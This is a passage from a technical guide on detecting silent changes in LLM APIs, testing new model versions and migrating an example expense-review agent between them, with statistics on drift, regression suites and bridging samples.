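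If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of them fail, an average test score falls by at most 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was more struck by the apparent lack of ordinary software tests. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a small test can check whether the most probable token is kept without anyone judging the quality of an answer.

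In the spring of 2026 something similar happened in the tools built on top of the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one coding evaluation by 3%. It had undone all three changes by April 20.

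None of this affected the plain API, so an expense agent that called `claude-sonnet-4-6` directly would have been fine. One built on the toolkit could have lost its earlier reasoning about a suspicious hotel bill after waiting two hours for a manager's reply. As in 2025, Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problems users reported, and its evaluations didn't show them at first. The company running the agent can set the reasoning effort explicitly so that a change to the default doesn't affect it. To track the other changes, it needs to record the toolkit version as well as the model, because Anthropic released the fixes in numbered versions of its software.

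### Tracking probabilities instead of answers

An answer carries little information about the model that wrote it. If a model gives "Hello" a probability of 60% one week and 55% the next, most of its answers will still begin with "Hello", and a customer would need a great many answers to notice the change. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens, as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to detect changes with very short requests.

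Their test sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly from request to request because of the rounding described above, so the test repeats the request, for example ten times in an earlier period and ten times in a later one. For each token *i*, it then calculates the average log probability in the earlier period, a_i, and in the later one, b_i. The statistic is the average distance between them over all *n* tokens that appeared:

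S = (|a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

Suppose only two tokens appear. "Hello" averages −0.50 in the first period and −0.62 in the second, while "Hi" averages −1.20 and then −1.10. S is (0.12 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.11.

To find out whether 0.11 is large for this model, the researchers use a *permutation test*. They pool all 20 results, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten and recalculate S. If nothing has changed, the S from the real split into earlier and later results should be typical of the random splits. If only three random splits in a thousand give an S of 0.11 or more, the *p-value* is 0.003 and the model has probably changed. The method needs no theory about how the noise behaves, because the shuffled results already contain it.

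Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They had trained some copies a little further, added random noise to the weights of others and deleted some of the weights in the rest. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. It often detected even a single step of further training, although all the methods they compared had trouble with LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less.

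They estimate that hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year for each model at the rates OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. This covers one request an hour, with each test comparing results collected over a longer period. Sending a full set of 20 requests every hour would cost about $2.84 a year at the same rates.

The researchers then monitored 189 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) from ten providers for over four months, a combined 42.8 years of observation across all endpoints. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these were on Azure's four endpoints, and none were on OpenAI's 19. One of the Azure changes was in GPT-4o, but a GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's own service showed no change from June to December 2025.

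For this part of the study, they compared each day's 24 results with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They didn't rely on p-values because an hourly test at the usual 5% threshold would raise more than 400 false alarms a year. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the 37 changes are large, and smaller ones would not have counted.

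The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The alarms are therefore mostly unconfirmed, but they are unlikely to be noise because the threshold was so high.

The method's main weakness is that many APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, 23% of the endpoints that responded (164 of 710) returned them. The study covered ten providers but not Anthropic, so it offers no direct evidence about the expense agent's model.

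### Prompts with two equally good answers

The same group later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the answers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

A tie is useful because of how sampling works at a low temperature. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by *d*, the leading token's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). Here is what happens at different temperatures when a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05:

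| Prompt | Temperature | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly tied | 1 | 50% | 51% |
| Scores exactly tied | 0.01 | 50% | 99% |
| One token ahead by 1 | 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At a temperature of 0.01, the tied prompt goes from giving two answers equally often to giving one of them nearly every time, so a few requests are enough to detect the change. A prompt with one clearly most likely answer gives that same answer before and after. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise from a small change in the weights shrinks to zero if the prompt has no tie, but grows without limit for nearly every kind of change if it has one.

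Exact ties should be extremely rare, but the researchers found them easily, and they think limited numerical precision and varying server load are responsible. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Every later check sends each of the five prompts three times.

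Three answers per prompt can be enough because there are five prompts. A prompt with a perfect tie will give the same answer three times in a row about a quarter of the time, but the chance that all five will do so is about one in a thousand. The researchers counted a change only if the distance from the reference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

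The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found that eight had changed. One change matched an entry in a public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI had begun sending requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with about twice as many weights. A customer with the old name in its release record would have appeared to have a pinned model, because the name included a version number. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, at about the time that Together AI redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers suspect a similar swap, but neither host confirmed it.

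B3IT doesn't work everywhere either. In a larger search, it found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. On Amazon Bedrock, it couldn't monitor OpenAI's two open models because the service hides their reasoning, which includes the first token.

Testing at temperature zero is also becoming harder with closed models, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both removing customers' access to the temperature setting. Even on an older API version that still allows it, a test at zero might not reflect the expense agent's normal requests. For example, it could miss Anthropic's text watermark, which may not appear when a request changes the temperature.

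### Comparing longer answers

If an API returns neither log probabilities nor a visible first token, the customer can still compare ordinary answers. The best-known method is Model Equality Testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2025. The customer sends 25 prompts at a temperature of 1, collects 50-token answers, and counts the positions at which any two answers to the same prompt differ. If the model hasn't changed, an answer from March and one from June should differ about as much as two answers from March do. If the March and June answers differ more than that, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

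The usual way to compare such methods is by their *AUC*, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Chauvin and colleagues measured the following values in their two papers:

| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the API must allow | Log probabilities | Temperature near zero, visible first token | Ordinary text answers |
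| What the test compares | Probabilities of the first token | Which first tokens appear | Answers of up to 50 tokens |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67, or 0.88 in a version at temperature zero |
| Hourly monitoring for a year | $0.14 | $2.20 | $146, or $67 for that version |

The gap between the two cheap methods is smaller than it looks, because B3IT's price covers 15 requests an hour and log-probability tracking's covers one. The two papers also used different sets of small models, so a 0.02 difference in AUC is not meaningful. Model Equality Testing clearly costs more and misses more small changes, but it is designed to compare whole answers, and both comparisons come from the inventors of the rival methods. Something like it may be the only choice for a company that can't see log probabilities or set the temperature.

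*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which works similarly. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how far the new answers are from the old ones. It uses the same prompts for every model, so it doesn't need to search for border inputs. It adds up the evidence over successive checks and accounts for repeated testing, so running it for months doesn't produce a steady stream of false alarms.

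In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues found that the monitor raised an alarm at the first check after a change to the model, its version, its precision or the software that ran it. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, they also monitored the open model Kimi K2 on several commercial hosts. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm at nearly every check. An alarm is of little use to customers of a service like DeepInfra's, because there is no stable period to compare with.

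### The risk over ninety days

The 42.8 years of monitoring make it possible to estimate how likely a pinned model is to change during a task. If changes happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of at least one change in a task lasting *t* years is

1 − exp(−r × t).

With 37 changes in 42.8 years, *r* is 0.86 per year. A 90-day task lasts 90/365 of a year, so the exponent is −0.21 and the probability of at least one change during the task is about 19%.

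The calculation for OpenAI is slightly different, because seeing no changes in 6.9 years doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate were *r* changes a year, the probability of seeing none would be exp(−6.9 × *r*). This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.43. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one alarm, so 0.43 a year is a 95% upper bound, which corresponds to a risk of about 10% over 90 days.

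| Where the models ran | Years observed | Changes | Changes a year | Risk in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 19% |
| Six hosts of open models | 31.4 | 34 | 1.08 | 23% |
| Fireworks only | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 42% |
| OpenAI only | 6.9 | 0 | At most 0.43 | At most 10% |

The 19% average fits few customers, because 34 of the 37 changes were in open-weight models on third-party hosts. Customers might expect the most stability there, since anyone can download the same files. A company that rents an open model faces a higher risk than the average, and that risk depends heavily on the host. It may be higher still, since the B3IT study found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint a year, or a 45% chance of at least one change over 90 days, although the researchers had picked cheap endpoints and 23 days is a short time.

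OpenAI's 10% is less reassuring than it seems because the calculation treats its 19 endpoints as independent, when a new version of the sampling code could reach all of them at once. For changes of that kind, 19 endpoints provide no more evidence than one. The researchers watched each endpoint for only about four and a half months on average, so the absence of alarms rules out only a rate above about eight such changes a year. The evidence also comes from 2025, when the endpoints included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI is about to retire.

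These figures cover detectable changes in the probabilities for the letter "x", so they don't measure the risk that an employee will get a wrong decision. Many of the changes might not affect a single claim. But the figures also omit small shifts, because the threshold is high, and some serious faults wouldn't register at all.

### What an alarm leaves open

These tests, which are good at finding small changes that affect every request, are poor at finding large changes that affect only a few. They would probably have missed the routing bug of August 2025, for example. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong servers about once in five days when the bug affected 0.8% of traffic, and about four times a day at the rate of the worst hour, so its daily averages would barely have changed.

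They also test very little of what the expense agent does. The prompt "x" includes no receipt image, so it couldn't have revealed the bug in September 2026 that made GPT-6 Sol read images badly. It also wouldn't reveal a stricter safety filter for medical claims, because the filter would let it through unchanged. Log-probability tracking and B3IT normally check only the first token, so they could miss a provider that shortened its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. Chauvin and colleagues think changes like that are rare. A fault in the sampling code could also make the service pick the wrong tokens while the reported probabilities looked normal.

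An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor reported a change on the host Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine broke down. The weights may not have changed. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. In one case on the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

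A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompts and return stored answers to them. This would be risky because other prompts could expose the inconsistency, and there is no sign that anyone has done it. Ordinary technical limits are a more likely obstacle. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens, which makes a one-token test more expensive. Some providers also restrict benchmarking, so a customer should check that its contract allows monitoring before starting.

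### After an alarm

Suppose the expense company runs a check every morning, and on Wednesday, October 14, the check raises an alarm. The company should first preserve the logs by switching off any automatic deletion and saving the requests, answers, tool results, times and request IDs for the whole review, along with the monitor's results. If it relies on the provider to store its conversations, some of them may soon expire. The agent can keep reading claims in the meantime, but it is sensible to hold back its decisions until the company knows more.

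The company should then repeat the check and rule out causes on its own side. A programmer may have updated the agent toolkit, or the test account may have moved to another host. The provider's status page or changelog may list the cause, although in August 2025 customers complained before Anthropic had found the causes.

If the alarm persists, the company runs the agent on the 200 old claims it used to measure noise. These contain real receipts and go through the same prompts and tools as live claims, so the company can see whether the change affects its work. If the new run disagrees with the earlier ones on three or four claims, the change probably doesn't matter much for the review, and a note in the release record is enough. If it disagrees on 15, the company has a problem and should be able to identify it by reading those claims. One run can miss a fault that affects only some requests,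 so it is better to spread several runs over the day and look for claims whose results keep changing.

The company then needs to find out when the problem began. It may have started well before the alarm, since some tests need many checks to confirm a change. The company should look through the stored results for the last check that was clearly normal and treat everything after it as suspect. Daily checks usually narrow the start to a day or two, while weekly checks could leave more than 300 claims in doubt.

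A provider's dates for a bug are useful, but the provider can revise them. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI companies, quoted Anthropic's September 9 notice, which gave August 5 to September 4 for the routing bug and August 26 to September 5 for a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models. The full postmortem of September 17 moved the start of Sonnet 4's output problems to August 25 and showed that the last routing fixes took until September 18. A company that had rechecked its decisions using the first notice would have had to start again, so it is safer to use the widest interval that the evidence allows.

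The company then has to decide which cases to redo. Suppose the suspect period is one week, in which the agent decided about 330 claims, and the provider has since fixed the fault. Even if 16% of requests had gone wrong all week, most claims with only one or two model calls would have been unaffected, but the company can't tell which. If the agent makes dozens of calls per claim, the fault would probably have affected nearly every claim. The simplest option is to rerun all 330, including approvals, because an employee whose claim was wrongly approved has no reason to complain.

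With normal noise of 2%, about seven of the 330 claims will come out differently even without the fault. If 25 do, the fault probably caused most of the differences, but the results don't show which ones. A person should therefore decide all 25, and the company should settle beforehand whether to ask employees to repay claims it approved by mistake.

A rerun is less useful if the provider changed the service on purpose and won't change it back. The snapshot's name is still in the catalog, but the old behavior is gone, so running the 330 claims again would only repeat the new behavior. The company can look for another host that still serves the old configuration, or it can test the changed service as it would any new release and decide whether the review can continue on it.

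## Testing a new version and moving work to it

Pinning a version only delays the move to another. Eventually the provider retires the snapshot or a better model comes out, and the company has to decide whether the new version can replace the old one. It usually starts with inexpensive tests and ends with risky ones. The company writes down what must not get worse, runs both versions on stored cases, and reads the cases where they differ. It then runs the new version on copies of live requests, and later on a few real ones, keeping the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

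Most open-source programmers seem to skip nearly all of this. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 GitHub code changes that appeared to replace a retiring model. Only 4.5% of their messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, though some programmers may have tested without writing it down.

### Deciding what must not get worse

In *regression testing*, programmers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to their software, and a single failure means that the change broke something. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) explains why this method doesn't carry over directly to language models. The researchers had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments as toxic or harmless, and compared all ten pairs of older and newer models. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, so a rule against any new error would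 have blocked nearly every update.

Overall accuracy was too coarse a test because the new errors were concentrated in certain kinds of cases. In one set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed testing *slices*, or groups of similar cases, and limiting how far each group's score may fall. They also proposed recording the prompt's version, since the same update can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another. Between two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% when the prompt contained only an instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when it also included two examples.

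Chishti and colleagues turned this advice into a procedure. The company first writes a *production contract*, a list of requirements for the model's output. It then builds a regression suite sorted by type of risk. A *compatibility gate* blocks the update if any category misses its threshold. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring that 95% of database code pass its tests, all JSON (a text format that programs read) be valid, and no code break a security rule.

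A contract for the expense agent might look like this:

| Risk | A test case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | A hotel bill in yen | The payment system can read every answer |
| Wrong approval | The same taxi receipt filed twice | No approval in any run |
| Wrong refusal | A smudged but valid receipt | At most 2 points more refusals than the old version |
| Unwanted action | A claim with no receipt | One email to the employee and nothing else |
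| Privacy | A pharmacy receipt | The note to the manager doesn't name the medicine |
| Cost and delay | An ordinary week of claims | At most 20% above the present level |

The company should set these limits before it sees any results, because it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards. Chishti and colleagues concede that they chose their own thresholds by intuition. A version can also get a perfect score on a short list by chance. One that wrongly approves 5% of duplicate claims would still get 20 in a row right about 36% of the time.

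Past mistakes are the easiest source of test cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, and including both cases where the agent should act and cases where it should hold back. *From weeks to a day* (Saberidokht) describes a similar set at Airbnb, which deliberately contains more past incidents and rare languages than normal traffic does. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes also testing each update on a fresh set of cases. This is sensible because a company that has adjusted its prompt to the same 50 claims through three upgrades will do well on those claims but may not on others.

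### Format failures behind a good average

Chishti and colleagues tried their procedure on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts that asked for login code, code for checking data, or structured output such as JSON, and ran each prompt three to five times. The login and database code stayed stable, but the structured output varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in an extra layer of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and some models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Three models returned empty JSON on one task because of security concerns.

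An average can hide failures like these. If two of the 25 prompts fail every time, the average drops by eight points. Small gains on the other 23 could cancel out that drop, even though the program that reads the JSON would still stop working.

The researchers ran a small trial by hand in Claude's web interface, which doesn't show fixed version identifiers, so they could record only the visible model name and the time. Some comparisons were between small and large models, which isn't what happens in a normal upgrade. The researchers suspected a silent update when a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but with so few runs, chance is at least as likely an explanation. The study helps identify which failures to look for, but it doesn't show how common they are.

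Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the format problem on a larger scale. They sent GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 300 prompts, 50 times each, with exact instructions about the form of the answer. The newer model scored 3.9 points lower under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring, which ignores surface formatting. Software that required the exact format would therefore have failed more often, though a person reading the answers would hardly have noticed a decline.

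### Running both versions several times

Xu and Wu also show why one run of each version is not enough. Besides the 300 prompts on form, they used 600 questions on mathematics and specialist knowledge to compare GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in pairs. They counted a question as having regressed if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions regressed. They picked tests that these models sometimes fail, so routine work would probably show fewer changes.

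They then drew one answer per question from each model, as a company short on time might. Across all the comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these came from questions that had really regressed, and eight came from questions on which the newer model was reliably better. Another 115 real regressions didn't show up. A company that investigated all 175 would spend half its time on questions that hadn't regressed and miss most of the real regressions.

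Fifty runs per case is too many for an agent that makes dozens of model calls per claim. Running 200 old claims even five times on each version takes 2,000 reviews, as many as the expense agent normally does in six weeks. The company could do fewer reviews by running every claim twice on each version and repeating only those whose results vary. It should still count five runs of one claim as one claim, because they all review the same receipt.

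Tests of an agent should check what it did as well as what it wrote. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models on 711 simulated office tasks, each run five times. A run succeeded only if the database ended in exactly the right state. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4 points lower than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7 to 9 points lower, even though Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. Toloka examined all 153 tasks whose results had changed sharply. In about two-thirds of the regressions, the new model had written a wrong value or done something extra, such as opening a second support ticket. An expense agent that made this kind of error might decide a claim correctly and then email the employee twice.

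Toloka sells evaluations, so it has an interest in concluding that public scores aren't enough. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and acknowledges that a hidden change in the serving stack could have contributed to the difference. A company can avoid this problem by running both versions on the same days and alternating between them.

Automated graders add noise of their own. At Airbnb, scores from a model that graded answers shifted by about 1% between runs on identical data, while engineers were looking for improvements of only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it whenever the same answer comes up, which happens often because more than half of the outputs from competing models were identical. This makes the scores repeatable but doesn't correct wrong ones.

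Checking the grader against human judgments deals with that problem. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Three people graded a sample of answers together. On Verint's own test questions, the best automated grader accepted about 90% of the answers they considered right, but also 37% of those they considered wrong. Casey and colleagues included these error rates when calculating the uncertainty of every comparison, so they could use the grader despite its mistakes.

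Verint also saved effort by doing the simplest checks first. It started with eleven candidates and dropped two that couldn't follow the required XML format before anyone graded their answers. A third model had the same problem, but adding a few examples to the prompt fixed it. Three more failed on correctness and one on speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region. Verint chose the cheaper Qwen3-32B, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

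### Measuring and reading the changes

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how far two versions differ. Let g_old(x) be the outcome that the old version chooses for request *x*, such as approve, reject or refer, and g_new(x) the outcome that the new version chooses. The drift between them is the probability that the outcomes differ for a request drawn from normal traffic:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)).

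The company estimates D by running both versions on a sample of claims and counting the disagreements. If the new version alone flags 5% of claims and the old version alone flags 2%, D is at least 7%. D is higher if one version rejects some claims that the other refers to a manager, because both outcomes count as flags and the 7% leaves out those disagreements.

D doesn't count changes within an outcome, such as when both versions approve a dinner but one approves $60 and the other $80, or when both reject a claim but the new version gives a worse explanation. D also doesn't show which version was right, and Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero is not in itself a failure. The company has to compare D with the disagreement between two runs of the same version, which was about 2% in the earlier example. It also has to measure D on ordinary claims, because a regression suite full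 of difficult ones will give a much higher figure.

People then need to read the claims on which the versions disagree. They shouldn't know which version made which decision, or they may favor the new one because somebody has already decided to buy it. In some cases the new version's decision will be better, and in others the travel policy will turn out to be unclear. If the policy doesn't say whether a hotel breakfast counts as a meal, the company should settle that before deciding that either version was wrong.

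Rewriting the prompt for the new model may not help. Casey and colleagues tried manual changes and two automatic tools with Nova 2 Lite, and none of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company that had more trouble moving its business search product, Tursio, through successive GPT versions. The developers analyzed what failed each time and built a permanent set of tests, all of which the company has to run again after any change to the prompt.

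### From copied traffic to a small share

Stored cases can't cover everything that employees will send. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends *shadow deployment* for high-risk uses. The new version receives copies of live requests, and the company records its answers without acting on them. For the expense agent, the programmers have to substitute a dummy for every tool that sends an email or makes a payment. They also have to hide the old version's decision on each claim from the new version, which searches past claims and could copy it.

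Shadow deployment works less well when the agent depends on replies. If the new version writes a question to an employee about a missing receipt, the question never goes out, so the test can't show how the version would have used the answer.

The next stage is a *canary release*, in which the new version makes real decisions for a small share of requests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests using 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and returning immediately to the old version if the results get worse. At Verint's volume, 5% is almost 9,000 questions a day. The expense agent handles about 67 claims each working day, so the same rule would cover between three and thirteen claims, far too few to learn much from.

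A canary release also deliberately treats similar cases differently. For two days, one employee in twenty, chosen at random, would have her dinner judged by a different standard. For this kind of review, it is better to extend the shadow run and have a person confirm the new version's first few dozen decisions. Companies can also start with their own staff. In early 2025, GitHub described running more than 4,000 automated tests and switching some employees to a new model before customers got it.

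The company has to be able to go back to the old version at every stage. It keeps that version running, decides beforehand which results will trigger a return, and lists the claims that the new version has decided so that someone can recheck them. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes a product that lets companies compare a new configuration of a customer-service agent with the current one on live conversations, pause the new one and roll it back. A company can't roll back to a model snapshot that the provider has retired.

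Companies that have these tests report quick upgrades. According to an OpenAI customer story, Intercom had test results for GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of its release and switched from GPT-4 in days. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) say in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that the video-editing company Descript measures quality, cost and speed in under six hours for each model change by replaying real users' projects. Anthropic claims that teams without such tests face weeks of work. These accounts come from the companies themselves or their suppliers, who have little reason to publish a failed upgrade, but it is plausible that having a test suite ready saves most of the time an upgrade would otherwise take.

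### A bridging sample for the expense review

Suppose the company has to change models after the first 2,000 claims. To find out whether the new version is stricter, and by how much, it picks 300 of those claims at random and has both versions decide them. These 300 claims are a *bridging sample*, because they connect the results from before the change with those from after it.

With the rates used earlier, the new version alone flags about 15 of the 300 claims, and the old version alone flags about 6. The other 279 get the same result from both and contain no information about which version is stricter. If the versions were equally strict, each of the 21 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The question is then how often 21 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6:

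p = 2 × P(6 or fewer heads in 21 tosses) ≈ 0.08.

The factor of 2 covers the possibility that the old version was stricter. This is the exact McNemar test. A p-value of 0.08 is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05. With 600 claims, the expected split is 30 to 12, and p falls to about 0.008.

Pairing makes such small samples useful. If the company compared 300 claims decided by the old version with 300 different claims decided by the new one, it would expect 24 flags from the old version and 33 from the new, and p would be about 0.2. Much of the variation would come from the claims, since one batch might contain more bad receipts. A paired test avoids this because it uses the same receipts for both versions. Chance variation in the models' answers adds about equally to both kinds of disagreement, so it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

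The splits above are averages, and a real sample could easily give 13 to 8. If the true rates are 5% and 2%, a sample of 300 would reach the 0.05 threshold less than half the time, and a sample of 600 about four times in five. The expense agent gets about 660 claims in two weeks, so a two-week shadow run would be large enough, as long as the old version is still deciding the claims.

### No difference found is not equivalence

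Suppose a manager tests only 50 claims and finds three that only the new version flags and one that only the old version flags. The p-value is 0.63, so she reports no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the flag rate runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 12 higher, so the test was too small to detect even a serious change. A company that treated "not significant" as "the same" would have an incentive to test as little as possible.

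To show equivalence, the company first has to decide how large a difference it would accept, such as 2 points either way, and then get a confidence interval that lies entirely within that range. If 600 claims gave 10 disagreements in one direction and 8 in the other, the interval would run from about −1.1 to +1.7 points, and the company could reasonably treat the two versions as equally strict. They still wouldn't make the same decisions, because 18 employees would get a different answer.

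Xu and Wu make the same distinction for single questions. They call a question "practically equivalent" only if the whole interval for the change in its success rate is within 20 percentage points of zero. They call it "inconclusive" if it is neither practically equivalent nor reliably changed. On the prompts with exact format instructions, 22% to 25% of questions were still inconclusive after 50 runs on each model.

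Which model a company chooses can depend on the standard it sets. Verint dropped Google's Gemma 3 27B because the interval for its change in correctness ran from −4.8 to +6.0 points on one test set, so the company couldn't be confident of an improvement. If Verint had required only that a replacement be no more than 5 points worse, Gemma would have passed that check.

The bridging sample also helps explain changes in the flag rate after the switch. In the sample of 600, the new version raises the rate by 3 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.9 to 5.1. If the monthly rate then goes from 8% to 11%, the finance director can see that the model change is enough to explain the rise, and she needn't suspect the staff.

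### What to do with the claims already decided

After the new version passes its tests, the company still has to decide how to treat claims from before the switch. It has four main choices, and none is both cheap and fair to everyone.

| Choice | Cost | Fairness problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finish old cases on the old version | Two releases run side by side until the last old case closes | Employees who file a day apart can face different standards |
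| Switch everything from a date | Little computing, but open claims need a handover | The date decides some results, and two models judge some open claims |
| Rescore everything | 2,000 reruns and about 140 changed results to review | People may lose money they have already received |
| Rescore only borderline cases | Someone has to identify them | Clear-cut decisions that the new version would reverse stay as they are |

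Finishing old cases on the old version is the best choice if the provider will serve the snapshot long enough. The company should treat the whole review as one case and switch to the new version at the next review rather than at the next claim.

*Switching everything from a date* is the simplest option and may be the only one when a retirement is close. The company should announce the date and publish the result of the bridging sample with its figures for the two periods. It can also rerun the 160 of the 2,000 early claims (8%) that the old version flagged. This finds the roughly 40 employees who would have done better under the new version, without reopening anyone's approval.

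*Rescoring everything* holds all employees to one standard, but it reopens about 100 approvals. Some results would change by chance, so a person should decide those cases. The company could promise not to reclaim money already paid, but then early claimants would keep an advantage and the rescoring would achieve less.

The evidence is against *rescoring only borderline cases*. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times to measure how sure a model was, and found that 63.8% of the new errors came on inputs where the answer had been the same every time. If the same share applied to the 140 early claims that would change, rescoring the borderline ones would catch about 51 and miss 89. Ma and colleagues tested old models on a different task, but Sheng and Lu also found in newer open models that the old version's low confidence doesn't fully account for the new version's errors. The method may not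 save money either, because running a claim 20 times on the old version to find out whether it is borderline costs far more than running it once on the new version.

### The cost of waiting for retirement

Testing takes work, so many teams leave a model in place until its provider retires it. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes away from retired models came after the shutdown date, and half of them came more than five weeks late. This doesn't mean that 82% of the applications broke. Two people who read a sample classified 40% of the late changes as repairs to a working product, and some of the other projects may no longer have been in use. Still, many teams clearly learned of a retirement from an error message.

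Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came late, compared with about one in seven when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. But replacing that API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. And 97% of the changes away from one GPT-4 preview came late despite six months' notice. Experience didn't help. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late changes was 73% both times.

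Some failures stayed hidden because the software returned a normal-looking answer instead of an error. In one project, an app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every picture after its model was no longer available. Similarly, an expense agent whose code treats a failed model call as "no problems found" would approve every claim. It should stop and alert someone when a call fails.

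A late upgrade also forces several changes at once. The new model may not support the old settings, so changing the model name in the code may not be enough. Along with the new model, the company may need a new API version, a new toolkit and perhaps a new prompt, all in the same week. If the agent then starts refusing valid receipts, any of the four changes could be the cause, and testing every combination of old and new would take 16 sets of runs. A company that starts early can make the changes one at a time and test after each.

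Most of all, waiting leaves less time when both versions are available. With 60 days' notice, a company can run the regression suite for a few days and a shadow run for two weeks, and still have about six weeks to fix problems or go back. If it waits until the last week before the shutdown, it has no time for a shadow run and almost none to go back. After the shutdown, it can compare the new version only with stored decisions, so it should run the old version on the whole suite several times before then and keep the answers.

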